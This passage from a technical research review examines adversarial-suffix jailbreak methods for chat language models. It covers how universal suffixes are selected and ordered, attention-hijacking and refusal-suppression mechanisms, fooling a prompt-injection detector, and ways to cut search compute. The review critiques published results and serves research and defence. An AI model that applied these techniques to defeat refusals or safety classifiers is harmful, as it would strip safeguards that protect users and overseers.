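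All four models date from 2023. Developers have since fine-tuned models to ignore planted instructions and reported near-zero success rates for GCG. However, in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) raised the success rate to as much as 96% in audits that used intermediate versions saved during fine-tuning.

### The effect of diversity

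To test the selection step, Huang and colleagues replaced the 50 chosen prompts with other sets of 50 and kept the rest of POUGH the same. The table gives success rates on test prompts for the 20-token threatening message.

| Training prompts | Test success |
|---|---|
| Rewordings of one question about staying healthy | 5% |
| One prompt from each of 50 clusters | 77.1% |
| The least varied prompts in the pool | 82.8% |
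| Random prompts, average of five sets | 84.3% |
| POUGH's selection | 92.6% |

The rewordings had an average similarity of about 0.79, compared with 0.31 for POUGH's selection, so they gave the search little more information than a single prompt would. A very uniform training set is clearly bad for universality, because a suffix can work on all the prompts by exploiting what they have in common.

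There is much weaker evidence that it helps to use prompts more varied than a random sample. The least varied prompts in the pool did about as well as random ones, whose five results ranged from 80.0% to 90.1%. Taking one prompt from each cluster should also give a varied set, yet it did worse than every random set. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of clustering prompts by meaning. POUGH's 92.6% is about two standard deviations above the random average, but it appears to be a single result. Huang and colleagues had also used test success on this target to choose both the threshold and the number of training prompts, which probably inflates POUGH's result slightly.

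Across all ten targets, POUGH averaged 93.41% with its own selection and 86.17% with random prompts. Its selection did better on every target, but two targets account for more than half of the total difference. The selection step ignores the target and so picks the same 50 prompts each time, which means the ten results are not independent tests of diversity.

The seven-point difference between diverse and random selection could be due to chance. The preprint gives a success rate of 87.0% with 20 training prompts and 78.3% with 40, while the 2025 paper gives 75.0% and 86.6%. Neither explains the change. If the rates changed because the search was rerun, two runs can differ by more than seven points.

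In the same experiments, the success rate was 46.4% with 10 prompts, 92.6% with 50, and between 85.7% and 90.7% with 60 to 80. Adding prompts beyond about 40 brought no consistent gain, and sets of 60 or more required at least twice as much computation as the set of 50.

### The effect of order

To evaluate prompt order, Huang and colleagues mainly measured speed. They compared POUGH's order with random orders of the same 50 prompts. For the threatening message, POUGH's order was faster than all ten random orders. The table gives the number of prompt-steps for two other targets.

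| Target | POUGH's order | Three random orders |
|---|---|---|
| False security warning | 2,195 | 3,453, 2,960 and 4,672 |
| Message about drugs | 2,518 | 12,112, 4,232 and 14,789 |

If order made no difference, POUGH's order would come first in all three comparisons only about once in 176 times. The effect of order on speed is therefore more convincing than the effect of diversity on success, although the size of the speed effect varies widely between targets.

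It is less clear why the order helps. Huang and colleagues report in the preprint that the reverse order, with the least similar prompts first, was even faster, and that both were faster than random orders. Prompts related to the target may make its words more likely from the start, which would give the search an easier first problem, but this cannot explain why the reverse order was faster still. They rejected the reverse order because it usually led to a success rate about 10% lower. This comparison no longer appears in the 2025 paper.

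Taken at face value, the main results show that ordering the prompts adds less than one percentage point to the average success rate, and selecting diverse prompts adds about seven. I-UGH, which uses neither step, averaged 85.50%. Random prompts in POUGH's order averaged 86.17%, and diverse prompts in the same order averaged 93.41%.

This comparison lacks a fourth combination, diverse prompts in random order, for which Huang and colleagues report running times but no success rates. Order might matter more when consecutive prompts are very different. If so, part of the seven points would depend on using diverse prompts and POUGH's order together. The time saved is just as hard to divide between the two, because they give no running times for random prompts in POUGH's order.

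## Suffixes trained on one prompt that work on many

So far, attacks have produced universal suffixes by optimising them on several prompts. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* that attacks on refusals don't need several prompts. They optimised each suffix for one request on one model, and fewer than a tenth of the suffixes also worked on many other requests and on other models.

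A search on one prompt can find a universal suffix by luck, because the loss on that prompt neither favours nor penalises suffixes that also work on others.

How often a suffix trained on one prompt works on others depends on the task. When the goal in the POUGH experiments was to get one exact reply to every prompt, the 50 single-prompt suffixes worked on an average of 0.6% of new prompts, so the best of them cannot have worked on more than 30%. Suffixes trained to overcome refusals can work on far more prompts.

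### Fifty suffixes tried on fifty requests

Huang, Shah and colleagues took 50 requests from the benchmark that Zou and colleagues had introduced and ran GCG on each one separately, for each of five open chat models. They then tried all 50 suffixes on all 50 requests and had the classifier Llama Guard 2 judge the replies. Let $J(q_i, x_j)$ be 1 if the suffix optimised for request $j$ produces a harmful reply to request $i$, and 0 otherwise. With $N = 50$, the results give three success rates:

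$$\text{ASR}_{\text{own}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} J(q_i, x_i)$$

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} J(q_i, x_j)$$

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} J(q_i, x_j)$$

The first rate tests each suffix only on its own request, the second averages over all pairs of suffixes and requests, and the third is the success rate of the suffix that works on the most requests. If a researcher optimises one suffix for each of three questions, and one suffix works on every question while the other two never work, the first two rates are 33% and the third is 100%.

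On Llama-2-7B-Chat, suffixes succeeded on the request they were trained on 34% of the time, while the best suffix succeeded on 88% of the 50 requests. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the figures were 2% and 18%. Zou and colleagues also reported 88% training success for a suffix optimised on 25 requests at once, although the judge and the exact requests differed.

The paper labels its results for the other three models inconsistently. Under the labels that fit both its text and appendix, the best suffix raised the success rate from 50% to 82% on Vicuna, from 92% to 100% on one version of Mistral, and from 78% to 80% on the other. The large gains are on models where suffixes often failed on the requests they were trained on.

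Huang, Shah and colleagues also claim that the average suffix does better across all requests than suffixes do on their own requests. Their appendix contradicts this for Llama-2. It appears to pool the suffixes from all five models, and the average suffix worked on about 1.4 of 50 requests to Llama-2. Even if all those successes came from the 50 suffixes optimised on Llama-2, these would have averaged only about 14%, well below the 34% success rate on their own requests. The five best suffixes averaged 61% and the five worst 0%, so strong universal suffixes are rare.

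The best suffix was chosen using the same requests on which its success is reported, but the result largely held up on new ones. On 50 requests from a separate toxicity dataset, the best suffix from Llama-2 succeeded 80% of the time on that model. Its success rate on the other four models fell by at most eight percentage points.

### Why a suffix can fail on its own request

A suffix that GCG optimised for one request often works better on a second request than the suffix GCG optimised for that second request. This means that the search usually stops far from the best solution. Huang, Shah and colleagues repeated the search with ten random seeds and found that the resulting suffixes varied considerably in universality.

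The request used to train a suffix also affects how well it works on other requests. Researchers took the five requests that had given the most universal suffixes and the five that had given the least universal ones, and ran new searches on both groups. The first group again gave significantly more successful suffixes. But the best requests varied with the random seed and were hard to identify.

A suffix's success on the request it was optimised for does not reliably predict whether it will work on others. On Llama-3, the best suffix reached 18% despite failing on its own request, while the best suffix that had succeeded on its own request reached only 6%. Keeping only the suffixes that succeeded on their own requests would therefore have discarded the best one on Llama-3, though it would have kept the best one on Llama-2.

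A third explanation is that the usual loss is a poor objective because it rewards one particular affirmative opening. That opening may be hard to elicit for some requests, even when the model could be made to comply in other words. To test this, Huang, Shah and colleagues developed IRIS, which adds an objective that targets the model's internal refusal signal, a pattern of activations that earlier researchers had linked to refusing. On Llama-3, success on the request a suffix was trained on rose from 2% to 50%. It reached 58% when they also replaced the standard target with text the model produced after they suppressed the refusal signal directly.

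The suffixes from Llama-3 also transferred better. The table gives success rates for one suffix per method on 50 held-out requests, in percent.

| Model | GCG | GCG with the refusal objective |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20 | 86 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 22 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 | 22 |

The paper's best-known figures, such as 76% on GPT-4o, come from combining the refusal objective with AutoDAN, a genetic search that starts from a handwritten prompt. AutoDAN without the objective succeeded 56% of the time on GPT-4o, so the objective added 20 percentage points. All of these models are from 2024 or earlier.

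### Attention to the suffix just before the answer

Huang, Shah and colleagues hypothesised that universal suffixes switch off refusals in general. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif investigated the mechanism. They studied more than 1,000 suffixes, each optimised with GCG for a single instruction on Gemma 2, and checked their findings on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Most suffixes succeeded on more than 2% of the instructions tested, and the strongest succeeded on 20% to 60%.

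Their explanation concerns attention, the operation by which a language model passes information between tokens. In each layer, an attention unit computes a weighted sum for the token at position $i$:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is the information supplied by the token at position $j$, and $a_{ij}$ is the weight it receives. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so if some tokens receive more weight, others must receive less. The sum can be split by source:

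$$z_i = z_i^{\text{request}} + z_i^{\text{suffix}} + z_i^{\text{other}}$$

In a chat, a few fixed tokens follow the user's text to mark where the model's reply begins. The model predicts the first token of its reply from the last of these markers, so the information gathered there strongly affects whether it starts to answer or refuses. Suppose the request receives 60% of the attention weight at these positions when there is no suffix. If a suffix then takes 70%, the request can receive at most 30%. Weights alone do not measure influence, however, because a large weight has little effect if the corresponding $v_j$ is small.

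Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif found that GCG suffixes dominate the flow of information to the markers to an unusual degree, and that more universal suffixes dominate it more strongly. This fits the idea that a general mechanism lets one suffix work on many prompts. The suffix and the markers stay the same when the request changes, so if most of the information at the markers comes from the suffix, the start of the reply depends less on the request. The model can still give a relevant answer because later tokens of the reply can draw on the request directly.

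A correlation between dominance and universality does not show that the attack depends on the suffix acting through the final markers, so they also ran attention knockouts. In these experiments, the researcher blocks attention between chosen positions and runs the model again. Blocking attention from the final markers to the suffix closes the route through the markers, but the tokens of the reply can still attend to the suffix directly. The attack would survive if it worked mainly through this direct route, but the knockouts showed that the route through the markers was critical.

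The attack needs this route, but that does not show that stronger dominance makes a suffix more universal. To test this, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif added a term to the GCG loss that rewards attention from the final markers to the suffix. The suffixes became up to five times as universal in some cases, without extra computation. They also reversed the intervention to weaken attacks, so the mechanism is useful for defence too.

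*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) adds evidence from experiments that directly change a model's computation. An attention sink is a token that receives a disproportionate share of attention from later tokens, as punctuation and the first token of a text often do. Tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks. Amplifying these sinks' influence raised attack success by up to 276%, and weakening it reduced success by up to 84%. These are relative changes, so a 276% rise would take a success rate from 10% to about 38%. The study traces the effect to the refusal direction, the same kind of internal signal that IRIS targets. The attention and refusal accounts may therefore describe two stages of one process, in which the suffix captures attention and the information it passes on weakens refusal.

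### Many cheap searches or one expensive search

A step on ten instructions takes about ten times as much compute as a step on one, so a researcher can use the compute for one ten-instruction search to run about ten single-instruction searches and keep the most universal suffix. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif compared one multi-instruction run with many single-instruction runs that used the attention term, at equal total compute. Although a typical single-instruction run was weak, the best one could beat the multi-instruction run.

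In a made-up example, suppose nine in ten single-instruction runs give a suffix that works on 3% of instructions, and one in ten gives a suffix that works on 60%. The average single-instruction run then reaches 8.7%. Suppose also that a multi-instruction run always reaches 35%.

| Single-instruction runs | Chance of at least one strong suffix | Average success of the best suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 8.7% |
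| 3 | 27% | 18% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 20 | 88% | 53% |

With ten runs, the best single-instruction suffix beats the multi-instruction one about two times in three, and by five points on average. This advantage comes entirely from variation between runs, because if every single-instruction run reached 8.7%, running more of them would gain nothing.

Twenty single-instruction runs use as much compute as two multi-instruction runs, so a fair comparison at that budget would keep the best of the twenty and the better of the two. How much the second multi-instruction run helps depends on how much such runs vary, which can't be measured from only one. When a researcher has enough compute for only one or two runs in total, there is little to select from, and the reliability of a single multi-instruction run matters more.

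Selection takes little computation compared with the search. Testing ten suffixes on 50 instructions takes 500 replies, while ten GCG runs with the original 2023 settings verify 2.56 million candidates. The gradient came from one instruction, but the suffix was chosen by testing on 50 others. The universal suffix therefore still depended on several prompts, but only at the selection stage, whereas multi-prompt methods use them to guide every step of the search.

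As with LARGO, choosing the best-scoring suffix can inflate its measured success rate. If 50 suffixes each have a true success rate of 5%, and a researcher tests each on its own random sample of 50 instructions, there is an 85% chance that at least one scores 12% or more. This effect is small compared with an 88% success rate, but it may have raised the 18% measured on Llama-3.

Another problem is how suffixes are selected for transfer. In their first experiments, Huang, Shah and colleagues picked the best suffix separately for each pair of source and target models. This requires 2,500 replies from the target to test all 50 suffixes, so an attacker could not just find the suffix on an open model and use it once. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, the best suffix from Llama-3 reached 50% on the requests used to choose it. In their later test on held-out requests, the chosen GCG suffix reached 20%. Chance in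 the selection alone would almost never produce such a large drop, so the two figures probably come from different suffixes or different kinds of selection.

### What raised universality on 100 held-out instructions

Most of these results are for the best of many suffixes. To test what a typical run achieves, Ben-Tov and Sharif compared the median universality of suffixes from different versions of the search. They used Gemma-3-12B-it, an open chat model from 2025, and ran each version on 15 harmful instructions with three random seeds, which gave 45 suffixes per version. They tried every suffix on 100 held-out instructions and averaged the scores that a trained grading model gave the replies.

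The basic version used MAC, a form of GCG with momentum that had done well in their ranking of search methods, and the standard affirmative target. They changed one part at a time:

| Change | Effect on median universality |
|---|---|
| A different loss on the same target | No consistent gain |
| Added attention term | Slightly below the basic version |
| Added refusal-signal term | Slightly above the basic version |
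| Target taken from a version of the model without refusals | More than 1.5 times as high |
| Search started from a handwritten instruction | More than twice as high, with much more variation |

The attention term did not help here, although it had raised universality up to fivefold in the earlier study. The two studies used different models and search methods, and the term's weight, which came from earlier work, may not have suited Gemma 3. The correlation between attention and universality does not guarantee that adding attention to the loss will help on a new model.

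The results also differ from those for IRIS, where the refusal objective accounted for most of the improvement on Llama-3 and the new target raised success only from 50% to 58%. Those rates measure success on the request each suffix was optimized on, whereas Ben-Tov and Sharif measured success on other instructions. A loss term can make it easier to overcome one refusal without making the typical suffix more universal.

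The better targets support the suspicion that the standard affirmative opening is an obstacle. A reply from a nearly identical model is probably closer than a stock phrase to what the tested model would say. The search may then need fewer tokens that force a particular wording, which are the tokens least likely to help on other requests. Ben-Tov and Sharif did not test this explanation.

They also tried a long handwritten template from earlier work, and every suffix optimised inside it scored above 60%. To measure how much the search contributed, they replaced the suffix with twenty exclamation marks. The template still scored 72%, compared with 2% for the exclamation marks alone. In single-instruction runs, optimisation added at most about six points to the template's average. High universality can therefore come from the text around a suffix, and without this kind of control, researchers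 may credit it to the optimised tokens.

In the appendix, they repeated the comparison with suffixes optimised on ten instructions at once, using seven random seeds per version. This raised the universality of most versions that did not use the template. Using targets from the model without refusals raised median universality to about 2.9 times that of the basic version. The attention term, which had not helped in single-instruction runs, gave about 1.5 times the basic median. So did a loss that ignores target tokens the model already predicts confidently enough. It is unclear whether these multiples are relative to the basic version's median on one instruction or on ten.

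Combining the attention term with the better target raised universality when the search used one instruction but lowered it when the search used ten. Each version had only seven suffixes, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

Optimising on several instructions therefore still improves the typical suffix on a 2025 model. This is consistent with selection finding strong suffixes among those trained on a single instruction. But the test does not show which approach is better for a given amount of compute, because Ben-Tov and Sharif do not state whether the searches on ten instructions had the same compute limit as those on one, and they compare medians rather than the best suffixes. Settling the question would require giving both approaches the same total compute, selecting the best suffix from each on one set of instructions, and testing those two suffixes on another set.

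## What a search step costs and how the cost is cut

Comparing searches at equal compute requires knowing what one step costs. A step computes a gradient and then verifies candidates, and forward passes serve as a common unit for both. Suppose the search computes the gradient on $g$ contexts and tests each of $B$ candidates on $v$ contexts. The gradient takes one forward and one backward pass per context. A backward pass counts as two forward passes, so the gradient costs $3g$. Verification takes one forward pass for every candidate on every context:

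$$\text{cost per step} \approx 3g + vB$$

With one context and 512 candidates, a step takes 515 forward passes, all but three of them for verification. With 25 contexts for both the gradient and verification, it takes $75 + 12{,}800 = 12{,}875$. The universal attacks in *Sockpuppetting* (2026), which combine an optimised suffix with a reply opening written by the attacker, use 25 requests and 512 candidates, so each step needs about this many passes.

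If the search computed the gradient on all 25 contexts but verified on only five, a step would take $75 + 2{,}560 = 2{,}635$ passes, about 4.9 times fewer than if it verified on all 25. Each additional context adds 3 passes to the gradient and 512 to verification. For a search that verifies on five contexts, computing the gradient on 25 contexts instead of five would therefore increase the total passes per step by only 2.3%.

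The formula is only a rough guide to running time. It counts a backward pass as two forward passes, which is the usual rule for training, where the backward pass also computes gradients for the model's weights. A trigger search doesn't need those gradients, so its backward pass may be closer to one forward pass. The formula also ignores caching, which lets a program process the text before the trigger once and reuse the result for every candidate. In the timings of POUGH by Huang and colleagues, verification took 76% of the time with 50 active prompts. When $g = v$, the formula gives a share of $B/(B+3)$, which is above 95% for any $B$ of 60 or more. Large batches of candidates probably use a graphics card more efficiently than gradient computations do, so the gradient takes a larger share of the time than of the passes.

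Verifying fewer candidates saves about as much computation as verifying on fewer contexts. With 25 contexts and 128 candidates, a step takes 3,275 passes, about a quarter of the original number. This may make the step only slightly worse. If the candidates' effects followed a normal distribution, the best of 128 would on average lie 2.6 standard deviations from the mean and the best of 512 would lie 3.0, so verifying four times as many candidates would improve the step by about 17%.

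### Which contexts verify the candidates

Most multi-prompt searches, including those of Zou et al. and Pasquini et al., verify candidates on the same contexts used to compute the gradient. This saves data but not computation, because a forward pass takes as much computation on a reused context as on a new one.

Zou and colleagues also recheck earlier prompts before adding a new one. This takes very little compute because they test only the suffix that won the step. Ho and colleagues check only the first token of each reply, which takes one forward pass per active passage. Checking full replies takes longer because the model has to generate them, but it is still little work compared with testing 512 candidates.

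Adding prompts gradually saves more computation than the recheck uses. If a search spends the same number of steps on 1 prompt, 2 prompts, and so on up to 25, it averages 13 prompts per step and needs about half the computation of an equally long search that uses all 25 throughout. *Sockpuppetting* nevertheless uses all the requests from the start, with the stated aim of saving computation. Each step then takes more computation, so any saving has to come from needing fewer steps.

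An attack could also compute the gradient on the current contexts and verify the candidates on a few stored earlier ones. A brief search found no published algorithm that does this, and therefore no measurements of the savings. With 25 current contexts and five stored ones, the formula gives the same total as above, 2,635.

Some methods store training data or triggers instead of contexts for testing candidates. *AdvPrompter* (2024) trains a language model to write a separate suffix for each request, and keeps earlier pairs of requests and suffixes in a replay buffer as training data. The method saves computation after training, because the model can then write a suffix for a new request without another search. QCG, one of the 14 methods that Ben-Tov and Sharif compared, keeps a buffer of its 128 best triggers.

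Small random batches also reduce the computation needed for verification. Ben-Tov and Sharif used them to find a trigger that makes a prompt-injection detector label injected text as harmless. They had 50 training examples but drew only a few at each step, for both the gradient and verification. The trigger still fooled the detector on the vast majority of 1,953 held-out injections.

For embedding models, a search can cover many queries at the cost of one. The trigger sits in a passage, and the model embeds the passage separately from the queries. If $z(t)$ is the passage's embedding and $q_1, \dots, q_N$ are the embeddings of the queries, all of length 1, then

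$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i^\top z(t) = \bar{q}^\top z(t)$$

where $\bar{q}$ is the average query embedding. The search can compute $\bar{q}$ once and then needs only one forward pass per candidate, however many queries there are. Ben-Tov and Sharif search against such an average. A chat model allows no such shortcut, because it processes the request and the suffix together, so every request needs its own pass.

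### Selection bias and forgetting

Testing candidates on fewer contexts takes less compute, but it makes the choice depend more on noise, and the chosen candidate looks better than it is. Suppose that none of 512 candidates changes the average loss over all contexts, but that each candidate's effect varies between contexts with a standard deviation of 1. Measured on 25 contexts, each candidate's average has a standard error of about 0.2. If the errors are independent, the best-scoring candidate will appear to lower the loss by about 0.6. With five contexts, the apparent reduction grows to about 1.4.

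Computing the gradient on the same contexts used for verification can add to this bias. Suppose token A has no effect on average but happens to lower the loss by 1 on the current sample, while token B lowers it by 0.4 on average and by 0.5 on this sample. The gradient is likely to put A on the shortlist because of the sample's peculiarities, and verification on the same sample then wrongly ranks A above B. On other contexts, A would have almost no effect and B would probably rank higher.

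AutoPrompt avoids this by scoring the candidates on a separate batch. Even then, the winner's score is too favourable, because it was selected as the best of many. An unbiased estimate requires contexts that were not used to choose the candidate, like the validation examples in *Neural Exec*.

The extra bias from sharing contexts is probably small in GCG. *Faster-GCG* found that the gradient's ranking hardly agrees with the true losses. The shortlist therefore depends only loosely on the sample. Most of the bias would then come from picking the best of 512 candidates, which separate batches don't prevent.

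Verifying on earlier contexts is instead meant to stop the search from undoing its own progress. A search that verifies only on the question about boiling eggs would accept a swap that turns the answer about Peru back into English. Testing the question about Peru as well would show that the swap raises the loss there.

The verification set should include some current contexts as well as earlier ones. If the gradient came from the eggs question and verification used only the question about Peru, a swap that helped with the eggs question and left Peru unchanged would show no improvement in the comparison. The search could keep improving on Peru without ever improving on the eggs question.

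The benefit of storing contexts also depends on how the search chooses them. If it draws them at random from one pool, a fresh sample guards against forgetting as well as stored contexts do, because those were random draws too. Storing contexts would help more if they came in a fixed order, or if the search kept the ones on which the trigger had recently failed. But if the search verified every step on the same five stored contexts, they would become a very small training set, and the trigger could overfit to them.

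### Screening candidates with a small model

Probe sampling, the method of Zhao and colleagues, reduces the number of candidates that the attacked model has to verify. A much smaller draft model screens them first. In the main experiments, the draft model was GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and the attacked models had 7 billion. One step works as follows:

1. Build 512 candidates as in GCG, and compute the loss of each with the draft model.
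2. Draw 32 of the candidates at random as a probe set, and compute their losses with the attacked model.
3. Compare how the two models rank the probe set, and express their agreement as a score $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
4. Keep the $(1-\alpha)B/8$ candidates with the lowest draft losses, and compute their true losses with the attacked model.
5. Take the candidate with the lowest true loss from the probe set and the filtered set together.

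When the models agree closely, the search relies more on the draft model and keeps fewer candidates. GPT-2's average score was 0.45, which leaves about 35 candidates in the filtered set. The attacked model tests 67 candidates in total instead of 512, and GPT-2's work takes about as much compute as nine more passes. By the formula, a step with 25 contexts would take about 1,980 passes, 6.5 times fewer than without the screening.

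The measured speed-up on Llama-2-7B-Chat was smaller. A step took 2.6 seconds instead of 9.2, which is 3.5 times faster, and needed about a fifth of the arithmetic operations. On Vicuna-7B, a step was 2.1 times faster. Adding simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a local optimum, raised the speed-up to 5.6 times on Llama-2 and 3.2 times on Vicuna. Annealing by itself cut the time on Llama-2 to 2.7 seconds. Accepting a worse candidate doesn't reduce the number of passes through the model, so the annealing-only version probably verified fewer candidates as well.

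Zhao and colleagues describe the score $\alpha$ as a Spearman rank correlation, but their printed formula has a factor of 3 where the standard one has 6. With 3, two unrelated rankings score 0.5 on average, so GPT-2's 0.45 would mean that it ranked the candidates no better than chance. Their pseudocode calls an ordinary Spearman function, which would make 0.45 moderate agreement, and this reading fits the results better.

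A higher score does not mean a better draft model, either. Flan-T5 had the highest average score of the seven draft models, 0.61, and the lowest attack success rate, 57%. Sheared-LLaMA, a pruned version of Llama-2, had the lowest score, 0.35, and the highest success rate, 91%. Part of the reason may be that a high score shrinks the filtered set, so the draft model's mistakes do more damage.

Probe sampling also raised the success rate for individual requests to Llama-2 from 69% to 81%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that screening adds useful randomness to a greedy search, but one of their own tests is evidence against this. They tried larger probe sets on 100 validation requests, up to one containing every candidate. With that largest set, the attacked model checks every candidate, so the search should make the same choices as GCG. It took about as long as GCG, as expected, but succeeded on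 87% of requests, compared with 66% for GCG. This 21-point gap is too large to be due to chance, so something other than the screening must differ between the two programs.

A later comparison also found almost no gain in success rate, so the speed-up is the better-supported benefit of probe sampling. *TAO-Attack* reports that GCG succeeded on 54% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat and probe sampling on 56%. All the success rates in that comparison are even numbers, which suggests a test on 50 requests, so the difference would be one request.

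Zhao and colleagues also ran the multi-prompt search on Llama-2. The suffix found with probe sampling worked on 92% of training requests and 93% of held-out ones, compared with 88% and 84% for GCG. The GCG figures are identical to those Zou and colleagues published in 2023, so they probably come from that paper rather than a new run. Zhao and colleagues give no separate running times for the multi-prompt search, but the saving should be at least as large there because screening reduces the number of candidates on every context.

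The method isn't limited to attacks. It made AutoPrompt 1.8 times faster on film reviews, where accuracy fell only from 91.4% to 90.6%.

### Momentum

MAC, introduced in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum* (2024), adds momentum to GCG. Like M-GCG, it ranks tokens by a running total of gradients, but it multiplies the previous total by a factor $\mu$ below 1 at each step, so older gradients count for less. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran MAC with $\mu = 0.6$. The current gradient has a weight of 1, the previous one 0.6, and the one before that 0.36, so these three carry 78% of the total weight.

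Momentum may reduce the number of steps a search needs, because the shortlist depends less on the noise in one gradient. It does not reduce the number of passes within a step. The earlier gradients were computed for previous versions of the trigger, but they are only slightly out of date because each step changes one token.

When the contexts change at every step, momentum also lets more of them influence the shortlist. With $\mu = 0.6$, the running total has about as little sampling noise as an average over four times as many contexts, so five new contexts per step would count as about 20. Computing the gradient on 15 more contexts would take only 45 passes, which means momentum is convenient here but saves little compute.

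MAC's gains over GCG are small. *TAO-Attack* reports that MAC's success rate was two percentage points higher than GCG's on each of three models. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's ranking at equal compute, MAC placed about one rank ahead of GCG, less than the 1.48 needed for significance.

### Predicting the gradient

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, from May 2026, removes the backward pass. The search runs the model forward, reads the hidden state $h$ at an intermediate layer, and predicts the gradient with a linear formula:

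$$\hat{g} = A h + b$$

The rest of the search is the same as in GCG. To fit $A$ and $b$ for one benchmark, Ciosek, Felicioni and their co-authors ran GCG for 25 steps on each of 80 prompts and recorded every version of the suffix. For each version, they added seven variants with one random token changed, which gave 16,640 examples in total. They then computed the real gradient for every example.

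The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on 320 held-out HarmBench requests. The last column shows the rates with one random suffix per request and no search.

| Model | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient | Random suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4 | 50.9 | 5.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2 | 19.4 | 8.1 |

With the predicted gradient, the search succeeded about as often but processed 1.5 to 3 times as many requests per second and produced 2 to 2.4 times as many successful attacks per second. On Qwen3-4B, a newer model, both versions succeeded on only about 5% of requests. The comparison with random suffixes shows that the search as a whole works, but not that the predicted gradient contributes to it. Testing the gradient's contribution would require running the search with random shortlists and the same verification.

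The speed-up is much larger than the cost formula allows. With 512 candidates, the gradient accounts for 3 of 515 passes, so removing it entirely would save 0.6%. Even with ten candidates, a step could become at most 1.3 times faster. The exact-gradient search on Llama-2 took about 0.4 seconds per step, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured 9.2 seconds on the same type of graphics card. The 2026 program may therefore have verified far fewer candidates, which would give the gradient a larger share of the work. But the formula gives a speed-up of 1.5 only with six candidates or fewer, so the backward pass was probably also slower than the formula assumes.

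Implementation details alone can make a search run about 2.5 times faster. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran their own version of GCG and a popular existing one with identical settings on Gemma-3-12B-it. The two reached similar losses, but 500 steps took about 60 minutes with their version and 149 with the other. They attribute the difference to engineering, such as avoiding repeated clearing of GPU memory. Differences like this are a reason to count operations as well as seconds.

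The best-known figure for gradient prediction, a 532% increase in successful attacks per second, comes from attacks that change embeddings directly. These attacks don't verify candidates, so computing the gradient takes most of the computation. The increase came with a drop in success rate, from 12.6% to 6.8% on Qwen3-4B.

In a multi-prompt search with 25 contexts and 512 candidates, skipping the backward passes would save 50 of 12,875 passes. The saving would matter more if other methods had already reduced the number of passes needed for verification. With probe sampling and only five contexts for verification, a step would take about 460 passes, and the 50 would be 11% of them. The predictor also has to be fitted again for each model, objective and kind of prompt, so it saves compute overall only if it is used for many searches.

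### Averaging over substitute tokens

ARCA and GASLITE, two other gradient-based searches, also average gradients, but over substitute tokens instead of contexts. To score replacements at position $j$, the search puts several random tokens $u_1, \dots, u_n$ there in turn and computes the gradient each time:

$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} e_v^\top\, g_j(u_k)$$

Here $g_j(u_k)$ is the gradient at position $j$ when the token there is $u_k$. Averaging over contexts helps when a token improves the attack on one question but weakens it on another. When the gradient at the current token poorly predicts the loss at a distant one, averaging over substitutes helps by using gradients measured at several tokens. A search with a single context can also average over substitutes, but this doesn't make a trigger universal.

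A search can use multiple contexts and multiple substitutes together, but each context then needs a separate gradient for every substitute. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran ARCA with 32 substitutes and GASLITE with 10. With 25 contexts and 32 substitutes, computing the gradient would take 2,400 passes instead of 75, or 16% of the passes in a step with 512 candidates.

Neither method ranked above PAL or MAC in the comparison. GASLITE also ranked below GCG on embedding models, for which it was developed. It differs from GCG in other ways, such as changing up to seven tokens per step, so that ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the averaging.

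### Fourteen methods at equal compute

Ben-Tov and Sharif's ranking from June 2026 covers several of these ways to reduce computation. They ran 14 methods on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-3-12B-it and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Each method searched for a suffix for each of 15 harmful instructions, using three random seeds. They limited each run to $3 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, roughly the number in one GCG run with the original settings, and ranked the methods by the lowest loss reached.

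PAL came first and was significantly better than GCG. MAC came second, statistically tied with PAL. HotFlip, which follows the gradient without verifying anything, was significantly worse than every other method.

The methods in the table used different numbers of candidates, so they could run very different numbers of steps on the same budget. The step counts are estimates from the cost formula, for a budget equal to 500 steps of GCG.

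| Method | Shortlist from | Candidates per step | Steps within the budget | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient | 128 | about 2,000 | about 3 |
| MAC | Gradient with momentum | 256 | about 1,000 | about 3.5 |
| GCG | Gradient | 512 | 500 | about 4.5 |
| RAL | Random numbers | 32 | about 8,000 | about 5 |

RAL took about 16 times as many steps as GCG, so its similar rank doesn't show that GCG's gradient is useless. PAL tested four times as many candidates per step as RAL, so the difference between those two doesn't isolate the gradient's value either. A better test would run the same method with the same number of candidates, once with real gradients and once with random ones. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG this way on one small model, and random shortlists did slightly better.

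Verification matters more than the gradient, since RAL did far better without a gradient than HotFlip did without verification. But the gradient accounts for only 3 of the 131 passes in a step of PAL, so it reduces total compute if it cuts the number of steps by more than about 2.3%.

The ranking also suggests that 512 candidates are too many for a fixed budget. Ben-Tov and Sharif built McPAL, which combines PAL's 128 candidates with MAC's momentum. When they ranked it with the other methods, its average rank was 3.26, compared with 3.49 for PAL and 4.03 for MAC. These differences are too small to be significant, but they are consistent with PAL's lead over GCG.

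Ranking the methods by attack success gave nearly the same order as ranking them by loss (a correlation of 0.90). The order also largely held on four embedding models, where PAL, MAC and GCG were again the top three. For these models, the loss was the similarity to an average of many queries, and the ranking by loss closely matched the ranking by success on held-out queries.

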